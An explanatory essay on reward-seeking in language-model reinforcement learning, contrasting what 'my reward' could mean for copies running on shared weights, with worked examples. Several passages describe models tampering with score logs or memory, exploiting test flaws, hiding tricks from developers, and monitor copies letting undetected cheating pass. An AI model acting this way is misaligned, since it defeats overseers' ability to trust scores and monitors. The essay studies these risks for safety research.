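# What a reward-seeking AI instance means by "my reward", and what follows for its copies

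## Reward, episodes and copies in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. AI companies apply this method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after first training them to predict text. Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than the text-prediction stage.

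Some AI safety researchers expect this training to produce models that pursue the score itself. Such a model would care about "my reward", but the phrase is ambiguous because a company runs one model thousands of times at once from the same stored numbers. "My reward" could mean the score of the run producing the words, the reward earned by any run, or a score's effect on the shared numbers. The meaning affects whether the runs have common or competing interests, which matters to anyone who plans to use one copy of a model to monitor another.

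### One training step

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given any text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore lead to many responses, and the probability of each whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities.

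Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the process as a loop of sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the weights to favour the better ones. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model writes a repair. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, assigns the score; here it is a program that runs a set of tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if they do not. The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline, a reference value for an ordinary score on this task. The difference is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the repair more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The simplest version of the rule, which goes by the name REINFORCE, is

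Δθ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its present weights, gives to y given x. θ is the full set of weights, and Δθ is the change to them. The reward is r, the baseline is b, and r − b is the advantage. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the logarithm of the response's probability rises as that weight rises. A step along the gradient makes the response more likely, and a step against it makes it less likely. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

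A model with only two possible responses, A and B, shows what the baseline does. A single weight θ sets the chance of A at 1/(1 + e^−θ). The chance starts at 0.5, where the gradient is +0.5 if the model picks A and −0.5 if it picks B. The grader gives 11 to A and 10 to B, and α is 0.4. Without a baseline, picking A moves the weight by 0.4 × 11 × 0.5 = +2.2, and picking B moves it by 0.4 × 10 × (−0.5) = −2.0. The average movement is +0.1, towards the better response, but any single attempt moves the weight a long way towards whichever response the model picked. With a baseline of 10.5, A scores above the baseline and B below it, so either pick moves the weight by +0.1 and raises the chance of A to about 0.525. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this steadying of the gradient as the reason for using a baseline.

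The example also shows that high reward does not imply strong reinforcement, since B earned 10 points and still became less likely. If the grader added a hundred points to both scores and the baseline rose by the same amount, the weight would change exactly as before. The source of the baseline therefore matters. It may be the average score of several attempts at the same task or, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the output of a value function, a model that predicts how much reward is still to come.

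The grader usually scores a response once, at the end, so a single advantage multiplies the gradient for every token in it. A useful line of code and an irrelevant remark beside it get the same weight. Developers generally add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Even without the penalty, the result depends heavily on the starting point, because training can only strengthen responses that the model produces. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for writing a particular film quotation. A model that initially wrote it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after some forty steps without progress, while a smaller one that began at about 0.5% never learned it. With partial credit, where the score rose as the output came closer to the target, training could teach behaviour that had almost no probability at the start.

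### Many instances, one set of weights

An instance is one run of a model in one context, such as a single conversation or a single attempt at a task. Copies are instances that run on the same weights. Training uses many copies. In a small experiment, Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, drew 32 prompts at each step and had the model attempt each one 16 times, so 512 instances contributed to each of the 100 updates. In a much larger case, Lambert reports that the developers of a model named Beam ran more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, or about forty per second.

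The algorithm computes the REINFORCE term for each attempt and combines the terms into one change. For N attempts, with Aᵢ as the advantage of attempt i, the update is

Δθ = α × (1/N) × Σ Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

In a batch of 512 attempts, each attempt supplies one term of the sum. Terms that would change the weights in the same way add up, while opposite terms cancel. Every later instance runs on the new weights, even if its task is unrelated to those in the batch.

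In training, reward is a number that a program multiplies by a gradient. The instance that earned a score has normally finished by the time the score has any effect, and the training rule doesn't deliver anything to it. A person who earns a bonus can spend it, but it is much less clear what a finished instance gets from its score. So if a model acquires a meaning for "my reward", it has to come from somewhere other than the formula.

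Each score belongs to an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, and points out that it need not match a transcript. A model may write code and then, in the same conversation, answer a question about whether it cheated. If the answer gets its own score, the code and the answer belong to different episodes. A single episode can also span several instances, if their work is scored together.

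### Reward-seekers and models that merely score well

A reward-seeker is a model that represents the reward process and chooses actions because it expects them to score well. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a model may collect a great deal of reward without any internal notion of reward, and it is reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its actions.

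Two models might both repair the faulty program, one because the user needs a working program and the other, a reward-seeker, because it expects the grader to run the tests. They write the same code and get the same score. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If both models believed that the grader gives higher scores to long comments and that the user dislikes them, the reward-seeker would write long comments and the other model would not.

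Much behaviour that looks like reward-seeking falls outside the definition. Højmark and colleagues describe a video-game agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin but that learned to run to the right instead. Its aim was neither the coin nor the reward. Redwood Research likewise separates reward-seeking from rote tricks, such as writing the expected answers into a program to get past a faulty test. A model can do this from habit, without reasoning about a score.

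Reward-seeking also comes in degrees and varies with context. A model might rely on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat but reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training. It might want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as stopping its developers from modifying it. If it wants reward only as a means, whether its copies share interests depends on the further goal. The ambiguity of "my reward" matters most for a model that wants reward for its own sake.

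### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seekers, because the trained system may not seek the reward that the algorithm maximises. Turner sets a demanding test for a "reward optimizer", which must reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

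Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action; in his phrase, it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." For example, a trainer might press a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. When the trainer presses it, the robot's network is recognising trash and steering an arm, so those computations grow stronger. If the robot later works out that the button changes its network, that discovery alone gives it no reason to press the button, because no thought about pressing buttons has ever led to reward.

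Training that selects for high reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent scores only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reward-seeking, goal-seeking and red-seeking alike. Training therefore need not produce an agent that wants reward, even if such an agent would get the most. Turner argues this by analogy with evolution, which selected for spreading genes but did not make animals that care about spreading them. Turner adds that an agent with settled goals has reason not to press the reward button, since pressing it would train those goals away. Some mathematical results show that reinforcement learning converges on maximum reward, but they assume an agent that explores every option thoroughly, which no real agent does.

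Turner leaves open the possibility of reward-seeking. If an agent already thinks "this will be rewarding" when it acts, training may reinforce that thought, and Turner expects capable agents to have some secondary interest in reward.

Cotra (2022) makes the opposing case in *Without specific countermeasures*, which considers a model that understands its own training and is graded by human evaluators who make systematic mistakes. Such a model can often score higher by telling evaluators what they want to hear than by working honestly, and training pushes it to do so knowingly. Much of the disagreement depends on how often the highest-scoring behaviour differs from doing the task well. In the trash example the two never differ, so an agent that cares about trash loses no reward. When evaluators err in predictable ways, an agent devoted to the task scores lower than a reward-seeker, and the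 training update favours the reward-seeker.

Unlike Turner's robot, language models have read about reinforcement learning, graders and benchmarks before the first update, so the thoughts about reward that Turner's route to reward-seeking requires can be present from the beginning. Turner noted in 2022 that the essay had not yet analysed the effect of starting from a pretrained language model. Once such thoughts occur, they can spread even if the score does not target them. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the growth of untargeted traits from the Price equation, a formula in evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its association with reproductive success. Their estimates closely matched what happened in the language models they trained. Varied tasks may also favour reward-seeking, because attention to the grader can earn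 points in every task, whereas red objects earn points in only one. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking prevails if the tasks are diverse enough, even when its starting probability is very low.

Scores in training cannot settle the dispute, because each side describes a model that would score very well, as Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) observe in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Later experiments instead changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training often did what they believed the grader rewarded, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

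### Whether two copies want the same thing

Suppose a developer has two copies of a reward-seeker working on different tasks. The developer asks each what it wants, and each writes "my reward". Their identical words and weights do not settle whether they want the same thing. Two tennis opponents who both say "I want to win" want incompatible things, while two supporters of the same football club who both say "I want us to win" want the same thing.

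Two copies are aligned if they rank outcomes the same way, indifferent if neither cares what the other gets, and rivals if one's gain is the other's loss. In the pairs below, the first number is the first copy's score and the second number is the second copy's. Copies that both care about the total score are aligned, since both prefer (1, 1) to (1, 0) and rank (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally. Copies that each care only about their own score are indifferent as long as the scores are independent. The first copy, for example, ranks (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally. If the same two copies compete for a single point, so that only (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, they become rivals even though each still cares only about its own score.

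All three terms describe interests, which do not determine behaviour on their own. Aligned copies can work against each other if one believes that the grader favours short answers and the other believes that it favours long ones. Behaviour also depends on how copies reason about each other. Suppose two copies that care only about their own scores can each give up one point so that the other gains two. A copy that takes the other's choice as given will keep its point, since giving it up lowers its score whatever the other does. If both reason that way, neither gains anything. A copy that expects the other to make the same choice, because they share the same weights and prompt, will give up its point. If both reason that way, each gains one point overall.

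## How to state the three readings as preferences

A preference is definite when it ranks any two outcomes or counts them as equal. "The model wants its reward" does not state a definite preference. An instance might be able to raise its recorded score without impressing the grader, or to give up part of its own score so that another copy gains more, and the phrase doesn't determine whether it would do either. That depends on which step of the scoring process the model values and whose reward it counts.

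### Which step the model values

When an instance repairs the faulty program, a grader judges the repair, another program records a number in a log, the training algorithm reads a number from memory, and the weights change. As long as these steps agree, a model that values one of them will promote them all. They disagree when something in the process breaks or the model interferes with it.

Suppose a person grades the repair, which would earn 0.4 as it stands, and the instance has time for one more action. It can improve the repair, or it can exploit a security flaw to change either the log or the number in memory.

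| Last action | Grader's approval | Recorded number | Number used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the repair | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Change the log | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Change the number in memory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A model that values approval improves the repair, one that values the record changes the log, and one that values the number used in training changes the memory. Redwood Research expects the third model to exploit a flaw that lets it do so, even if the program fails its tests and the log shows a low score.

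The weight update is a separate step because it depends on the baseline as well as the score. If both rise by a hundred points, a model that values the number gains a hundred points, while a model that values the update gains nothing. When developers score a model only to evaluate it, the model can earn a high number, but no update follows.

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) draws a related distinction between wanting reinforcement and wanting to score well on the metric. A model with the second goal does whatever the training process would reinforce if it were still running. The two goals lead to different behaviour once training has stopped, or if the model can edit the code that evaluates and reinforces it.

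The term "reward-seeker" covers all these possibilities. In an online discussion of the term, Meinke lists three questions such a model might ask itself: what the grader wants, what will update its weights, and what number sits in a particular memory location.

### Whose reward the model counts

The narrowest common meaning of "my reward" is the reward for the current episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* contrasts this with reward for a larger "self", such as all models that share the same weights. A still wider scope could include every model with the same name, or every system trained by reinforcement learning. The scope could also have a time limit, so that a model cares about other episodes this week but not next year.

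The scope can also be narrower than an episode. Many training algorithms reinforce each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and an episode has two actions, the first followed by a reward of 0.3 and the second by a reward of 0.7. The return is 1.0 for the first action and 0.7 for the second, since the second action came too late to affect the first reward. Redwood Research describes a model that cares only about the return on its current action, so even a single instance may have different goals from one action to the next. However, language-model training usually gives a single reward at the end, so without discounting every action has the same return. The narrower goal then leads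 to the same behaviour as caring about the whole episode.

The two questions form a grid, in which each of the three readings has a place.

| Step valued | This episode's | Any episode's on these weights | Anyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's approval | Own-episode | Type | Type, widest scope |
| Recorded number | Own-episode | Type | Type, widest scope |
| Number used in training | Own-episode | Type | Type, widest scope |
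| Resulting update | Update | Update | Outside the three readings |

Strictly, reward is the number used in training, so the third row gives the standard forms of the own-episode and type readings. The first two rows give close variants, which recommend the same actions unless the steps disagree. In the bottom row, a model may care about the change to the shared weights caused by its own episode's score or by all the copies' scores combined. Wanting to change a different model's weights falls outside the three readings.

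### The three utility functions

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If an instance is unsure what its actions will lead to, it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let Uᵢ be the utility function of instance i, eᵢ the episode instance i is in, and r(e) the reward of episode e.

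On the own-episode reading,

Uᵢ = r(eᵢ)

On the type reading,

Uᵢ = Σ r(e), summed over every episode e in the scope S

The scope S may contain all episodes on these weights, or all episodes anywhere. Two episodes that score 0.5 each count the same in the sum as one that scores 1.0. A model could instead care about the average score, which gives the same ranking as the sum when the number of episodes is fixed.

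The update reading needs one more ingredient. An update changes billions of numbers, and nothing in the numbers themselves makes one change better than another. A model that wants an update must want it for some effect. The natural candidate is the strengthening of the pattern, or stored disposition, that is guiding the instance. Let s(θ) measure how strong that pattern is when the weights are θ. Then

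Uᵢ = s(θ + Δθ) − s(θ)

For example, the pattern might be checking what the grader rewards before starting work, and its strength might be the share of tasks on which the model does this. If an update raises the share from 30% to 32%, the utility is 0.02. A model with this preference is close to what Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker.

### The running example: finish or help

Copies A and B are working on separate subtasks of the same software project. Each subtask has its own score, so A and B are in different episodes. B can spend its remaining time finishing its own subtask or fixing a problem that is holding A up. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* predicts that training on shared code will produce choices like this, because scores for separate subtasks give more precise feedback than a single score for the project.

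| B's choice | B's score | A's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish its own subtask | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Help A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

On the own-episode reading, B finishes its own subtask because 1.0 exceeds 0.6. On the type reading, B helps A because 1.5 exceeds 1.2. On the update reading, B's choice depends on the scores, the baselines, and how the algorithm combines the two episodes.

On the type reading, whether B helps A depends on whose reward counts. If A ran on a different company's model, a copy of B that counted only episodes on its own weights would finish its subtask, while one that counted anyone's reward would still help A. On the own-episode reading, B's choice depends on where the episode ends. If the grader gave A and B one joint score equal to the total, their work would belong to a single episode, and B would help A because that would raise the reward for B's own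 episode.

A model might also value other copies' rewards, but less than its own. Suppose B gives A's score a weight w, where w = 0 is the own-episode reading and w = 1 is the type reading. Finishing is worth 1.0 + 0.2w to B, and helping is worth 0.6 + 0.9w. Helping is better when 0.7w is more than 0.4, so w must be above about 0.57. If B helps A, its choice shows that it gives A's score more than about 57% of the weight it gives its own, but not that it values the two equally.

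### How identical copies can want different outcomes

On the own-episode reading, A and B disagree about whether B should help. A scores 0.9 if B helps and 0.2 if B does not, so A wants B to help, but B does not want to. Yet the two copies run on the same weights, and each would describe its goal as "my reward". They disagree because eᵢ in the own-episode utility function refers to a different episode for each copy. Philosophers call attitudes of this kind self-locating, or *de se* (Latin for "of oneself").

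*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) introduces the idea with a story about belief. Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and eventually realises "I am making a mess." He believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only the new belief explains why he stopped and checked his cart. The word "I" is essential to that explanation. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would lead him to check the cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry". If he had seen the messy shopper in a mirror without recognising himself, he would have sped up to catch that shopper.

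The same issue arises with copies of a model. Suppose the weights contained a desire for the reward of episode 4172. That desire would lead an instance to pursue its own score only if it believed it was in episode 4172. Every copy would want episode 4172 to score well, so the copies would share a goal. For each copy to pursue its own score, the shared weights must contain a desire for "the reward of the episode I am in", and each copy's context determines which episode that is.

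Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, applies the idea to desire as well as belief. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Neither knows or cares which of the two he is, and both like their world exactly as it is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but he would not want any further fact about the world to be true, because the world already has a god on its tallest mountain. Lewis concludes that the object of this desire is a property, which one inhabitant of a world can have while another lacks it.

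On the own-episode reading, A and B both want to be in a high-scoring episode. B's episode scores higher if B finishes its subtask, and A's scores higher if B helps A, so they rank the two outcomes in opposite ways even though they have the same desire. On the type reading, a copy's position makes no difference, so A and B rank the outcomes the same way if they have the same scope and information.

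Perry and Lewis would describe the case differently. In Perry's terms, all the shoppers who think "I am making a mess" are in the same mental state, which leads each of them to check a cart, but they believe different things because each "I" refers to a different person. Lewis prefers to say that people in the same mental state believe the same thing. He considers a madman named Heimson who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. If Heimson's state of mind matches Hume's in every relevant way, both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, and only Hume is right. On either account, two agents in the same mental state can have different interests, so a researcher who found exactly the same representation of "my reward" inside A and B would still not know whether they wanted the same outcome.

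A self-locating desire also depends on what a copy knows about its own position. Suppose a copy with the own-episode preference knows all four scores in the example but not whether it is A or B, and thinks each equally likely. If B finishes its subtask, the copy's expected score is the average of 1.0 and 0.2, which is 0.6. If B helps, the expected score is the average of 0.6 and 0.9, which is 0.75. The copy therefore hopes B will help. If it then learns that it is B, it prefers to finish its own subtask, although it has learned nothing new about the scores.

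Some philosophers deny that self-locating attitudes are a special category and treat them as examples of Gottlob Frege's puzzle, in which someone believes that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone cannot resolve the self-locating cases. Lewis's gods, for example, already have all of it. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, also still defends essential indexicals. The conclusion about copies holds whoever is right, because it requires only that "my reward" refers to one score when A uses it and another when B does.

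### Why success in training fits every reading

High scores in training do not show whether a model seeks reward, or which reading a reward-seeker holds. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a related argument about an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world is good, it may conclude that the goal was for the reward to be sent, and no observation can prove it wrong.

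Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number in the image and gives it to the agent as reward. The agent can form at least two hypotheses about its reward: that it is the number on the box, or that it is the number in the camera's image. The two numbers have always been equal, so both hypotheses fit all the agent's past rewards.

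The agent could distinguish between the hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the first hypothesis. Cohen expects an advanced agent to run such a test if it is good at forming hypotheses, understands the value of information and can run the test without giving up much. The camera hypothesis must also be plausible enough to be worth testing. It would not be plausible enough for an agent that only plays chess, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games.

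The interviewers ask whether the trainers could show the agent examples of the paper trick and mark them as invalid. Cohen replies that a slightly longer hypothesis would still fit those examples. If the trainers press a button to cancel a reward, the agent can suppose that its reward is whatever the camera records unless someone presses the button. Such examples might still help by making the unwanted hypothesis more complicated, and Cohen would like to see research on this.

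The argument carries over to language models only in part. Cohen's agent sees its rewards and is designed to maximise whatever reward turns out to be, so the experiment with the paper changes what it pursues. A language model in training normally doesn't see its score, and its goals may not depend on any theory about where scores come from. A model that values the grader's approval could learn that the number in memory is what changes its weights and still not want to tamper with it. The ambiguity in the evidence does carry over, because goals that lead to the same actions earn the same scores.

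This ambiguity applies to whose reward counts as well as to which step the model values. In most training tasks, one instance's actions do not affect another's score. An instance's utility on the type reading is then its own score plus a total it cannot change, so it ranks its options as it would on the own-episode reading. In the running example, suppose that B's help would be useless, so that A scores 0.2 whatever B does. On the own-episode reading, B gets 1.0 for finishing its own subtask and 0.6 for helping A. The type reading adds 0.2 to both, so B still finishes its own subtask. The update reading often gives the same result, because with a fixed baseline a higher score more strongly reinforces the behaviour that earned it.

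A model could therefore complete millions of independent tasks and earn the same scores whichever of the three readings it held. To tell the own-episode reading from the type reading, we have to give B a choice like the original one, in which it can raise A's score only by lowering its own.

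## Copies that each want their own episode's reward

On the own-episode reading, B's utility function does not include A's score. B would not give up 0.01 of its own score to raise A's score from 0 to 1, or to bring it back down. How the two copies treat each other therefore depends on how they are scored, and the same model can be indifferent to its copies in one set-up and compete with them in another.

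### How the scoring connects the copies

Suppose A repairs a program while B summarises a report in a separate session, and neither can affect the other's score. The copies are then indifferent to each other. If B became able to help A without lowering its own score, any other motive could determine whether it did. For example, a leftover habit of helpfulness might lead B to give A's score 0.01 times the weight of its own. B would then raise A's score by 0.5 if its own score stayed the same, but not if its own score fell by 0.01, because B values A's gain at only 0.005.

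Copies that need the same limited resource are rivals. Suppose A and B share ten minutes on a machine that runs tests, and each minute adds 0.1 to the score of the copy that uses it. Every minute B uses deprives A of 0.1, and B would give up as much as 0.1 elsewhere in its task for another minute. Copies can also compete for credit, for instance if the grader rewards only the first copy to report a bug. Group-relative scoring can also create rivals, but only among copies that care about the advantage and not just the score.

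A developer may also reward one copy for finding another's errors. Suppose B inspects A's repair and gets a point for a correct verdict, while A gets no points if B accuses it of cheating.

| A's repair | B's verdict | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Honest | Cheating | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating | Cheating | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cheating | Honest | 1.0 | 0 |

If A cheats, the copies want opposite verdicts, because B gains a point and A loses one if B exposes the cheating. If A is honest, both want the same verdict. B's reward doesn't depend on whether A cheats, as long as B can tell.

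Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that a reward-seeking instance would readily report another to gain reward for itself. This makes copies of a reward-seeker more promising as monitors than copies that share a long-term goal. A monitor gains nothing by hiding another copy's misbehaviour, and it risks a low score if the developers use the case for training. But the prediction assumes that the grader can recognise a correct verdict. If copy A cheats subtly enough to survive careful inspection, the grader will take A's work for honest, and copy B, the monitor, will score better by letting it pass.

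Copies' interests align when one reward covers their joint work. If A and B were scored jointly, B would give A any time on the test machine that A could use better, even though each copy would still want only its own episode's reward.

Two copies can be rivals over one choice and still agree about another. In the running example, A and B disagree about whether B should finish its subtask or help. If B found a third option that gave B a reward of 1.1 and A a reward of 1.0, both would prefer it to the other two.

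### Where an episode ends

Anyone studying how a model's copies relate to each other should therefore start by finding where the episode ends. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so finding its end mostly means reading the training code to see which score the algorithm applies to which actions.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) starts instead from the pressure that training puts on the model. Carlsmith's "incentivized episode" is the period after an action within which training directly pushes the model to care about the action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this episode can be much shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because no update responded to anything after 1 July. Carlsmith contrasts it with the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess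 or a conversation with a user. The two often coincide, but we can't assume that they do.

Only consequences that have already happened count towards the incentivized episode. Suppose an overseer rewards an action today because she predicts that it will raise profits next year. The update depends on her prediction, so next year's profits are outside the episode, even if the training produces a model that cares about them. A model can also learn a goal that extends beyond the episode for other reasons. In Carlsmith's example, training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes might produce one that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time.

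The two definitions usually put the boundary in the same place, but each can miss something. Carlsmith defines an episode as a period of time, which doesn't by itself settle whether two copies working during the same hour are in the same episode. The shared-reward definition does settle that, but it can overlook training pressure to act for the sake of a later reward. In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day is scored separately, so each day is an episode under the shared-reward definition, but training might still teach the agent to give.

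If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 11 points for taking and 10 for giving. If yesterday's agent took, today's agent gets 1 point for taking and 0 for giving. Taking earns one more point in both cases. Under REINFORCE, the agent draws a new choice each day from its current probabilities, so today's choice is independent of yesterday's, and the agent learns to take.

Other algorithms can go wrong here. Suppose an algorithm values each choice by the average score that has accompanied it, and suppose the agent tends to repeat itself, so that whichever choice it makes today, it made the same one yesterday with probability p. Then

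Average score when giving = 10p

Average score when taking = 1 × p + 11 × (1 − p) = 11 − 10p

At p = 0.5, giving averages 5 and taking averages 6, so taking looks better. At p = 0.9, giving averages 9 and taking averages 2. Giving looks better whenever p is above 0.55, even though it loses the agent a point every day.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested agents on a game of this kind, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent's opponent was its own previous move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers set every agent to ignore future reward. Agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost never learned to cooperate. Q-learning agents, which keep a running estimate of the score for each action, settled into cooperating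 about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Population-based training repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of agents with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation was also common under this method, especially in large groups.

Krueger and colleagues largely restored the boundary by moving agents between several copies of the game, so that a different agent collected the benefit of each cooperative move. This did not work in their simulation of a news recommender. The agents were all tiny and had no concept of reward, so the experiments show which behaviour an algorithm encourages but not what a language model would come to want.

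Carlsmith suspects that ordinary policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, keep to the intended episode by default, but he says he is somewhat confused about this. A good day brings more reward than the agent expected, so the update might strengthen whatever the agent did that day, including giving. With the numbers above, this effect seems to cancel out. If the agent gives half the time and the baseline is 5.5, giving on a good day has an advantage of +4.5 and taking has +5.5. On a bad day the advantages are −5.5 and −4.5. The updates do reinforce giving on good days, but over many days the average advantage is −0.5 for giving and +0.5 for taking.

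A model's behaviour also depends on where it believes its episode ends. Redwood Research considers a company that keeps training a model while using it, and scores each action by how much it is estimated to contribute to the whole deployment's success. The model might then regard the deployment as a single episode, and thousands of copies that used to be indifferent to each other would have a shared interest, even though their goal hadn't changed. A company could keep the copies' interests separate by giving each one a narrow task with a small budget instead of a share in an ambitious project, although the copies would probably work together less well.

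### Confession training

In confession training, for example, one transcript contains two episodes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers a user and is then asked to report on its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. The training algorithm applies that score only to the report, so the model's admissions cannot change the reward for its answer.

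*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and keep the reward it earned by cheating.

They illustrate the incentives with a hard programming task on which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. A reward-seeker trying to earn a point uses the trick, and then has to write its confession. Suppose a denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, while an honest admission, which the model can support by pointing to the trick, has a 90% chance of earning the point. The reward-seeker then does best by admitting what it did.

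This result depends on the boundary. Suppose the trick worked and a single reward covered the whole transcript, with an admission cancelling the point for the answer. Admitting the trick would bring an expected reward of 0.9, and denying it would bring 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the same model would deny it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both outputs. One task was to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences whether or not they had that many words. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting disobedient answers, but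 the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed nearly every time it disobeyed.

Barak and colleagues explain this by arguing that telling the truth is easier than lying. A model that cheated on purpose can readily produce evidence of it, and checking one specific admission is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. The explanation doesn't require a reward-seeker, since training might have produced a habit of candour. It also fits readings other than the own-episode one, since a model that values both rewards also does best to confess when an admission doesn't affect the answer's score.

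The readings predict different behavior if the model expects a confession to reduce later rewards. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* describes a model that stays silent because developers who learn of a trick will fix the flaw that allowed it, which would lower the scores of future episodes. An own-episode seeker would not have this reason to stay silent. While it writes the confession, it doesn't even care about the reward for the answer a few lines above, although it has the same weights and, as Barak and colleagues point out, can still draw on the internal processing that produced that answer.

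### Caring about a single action

A model's concern could be narrower still. A return-on-the-action seeker chooses each action to maximise that action's own return, which is the reward that follows it plus the discounted return on the next action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

With a single undiscounted reward at the end, such a model behaves exactly like an own-episode seeker, and no one could distinguish the two from its training record.

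The formula also shows that actions with different returns need not conflict. Once rₜ has arrived, the only part of Gₜ still undecided is γGₜ₊₁, and the model chooses its next action to maximise Gₜ₊₁. An action-level seeker can therefore trust itself with the next step. However, the earlier choice may not be the best one for the later action's return. Suppose γ is 1 and the first action can bring either 1.0 at once and 0.5 later, or 0.2 at once and 1.0 later. The first action's returns are 1.5 and 1.2, so the model chooses the first option. The second action's return counts only the later reward, so it would have been higher under the other option.

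Redwood Research uses the term "terminal allies" for actions that work towards the same thing unconditionally. For an own-episode seeker, all the actions in an episode are terminal allies, including those of other instances that share its reward. For an action-level seeker, an action has no terminal ally but itself. Its actions may still work together as long as their rewards all depend on one final score. But if the model could decide which actions receive the reward, an own-episode seeker would be content with a high score for the whole episode, whereas an action-level seeker would care only about the reward for the action it was taking at that moment.

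Developers can also separate the returns deliberately. *MONA* (2025) proposes giving each action its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how far the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The algorithm optimises each action for that sum and does not credit it with later rewards. Suppose a model begins a coding task either by writing a clear plan or by quietly preparing to exploit a flaw in the tests. The overseer gives the plan 0.7 and the obscure preparation 0.4, while the final scores would be 0.8 with the plan and 1.0 with the exploit. An own-episode seeker working for the final score prepares the exploit, but a model that seeks only the return on its first action writes the plan, because the exploit's later success would add nothing to that return.

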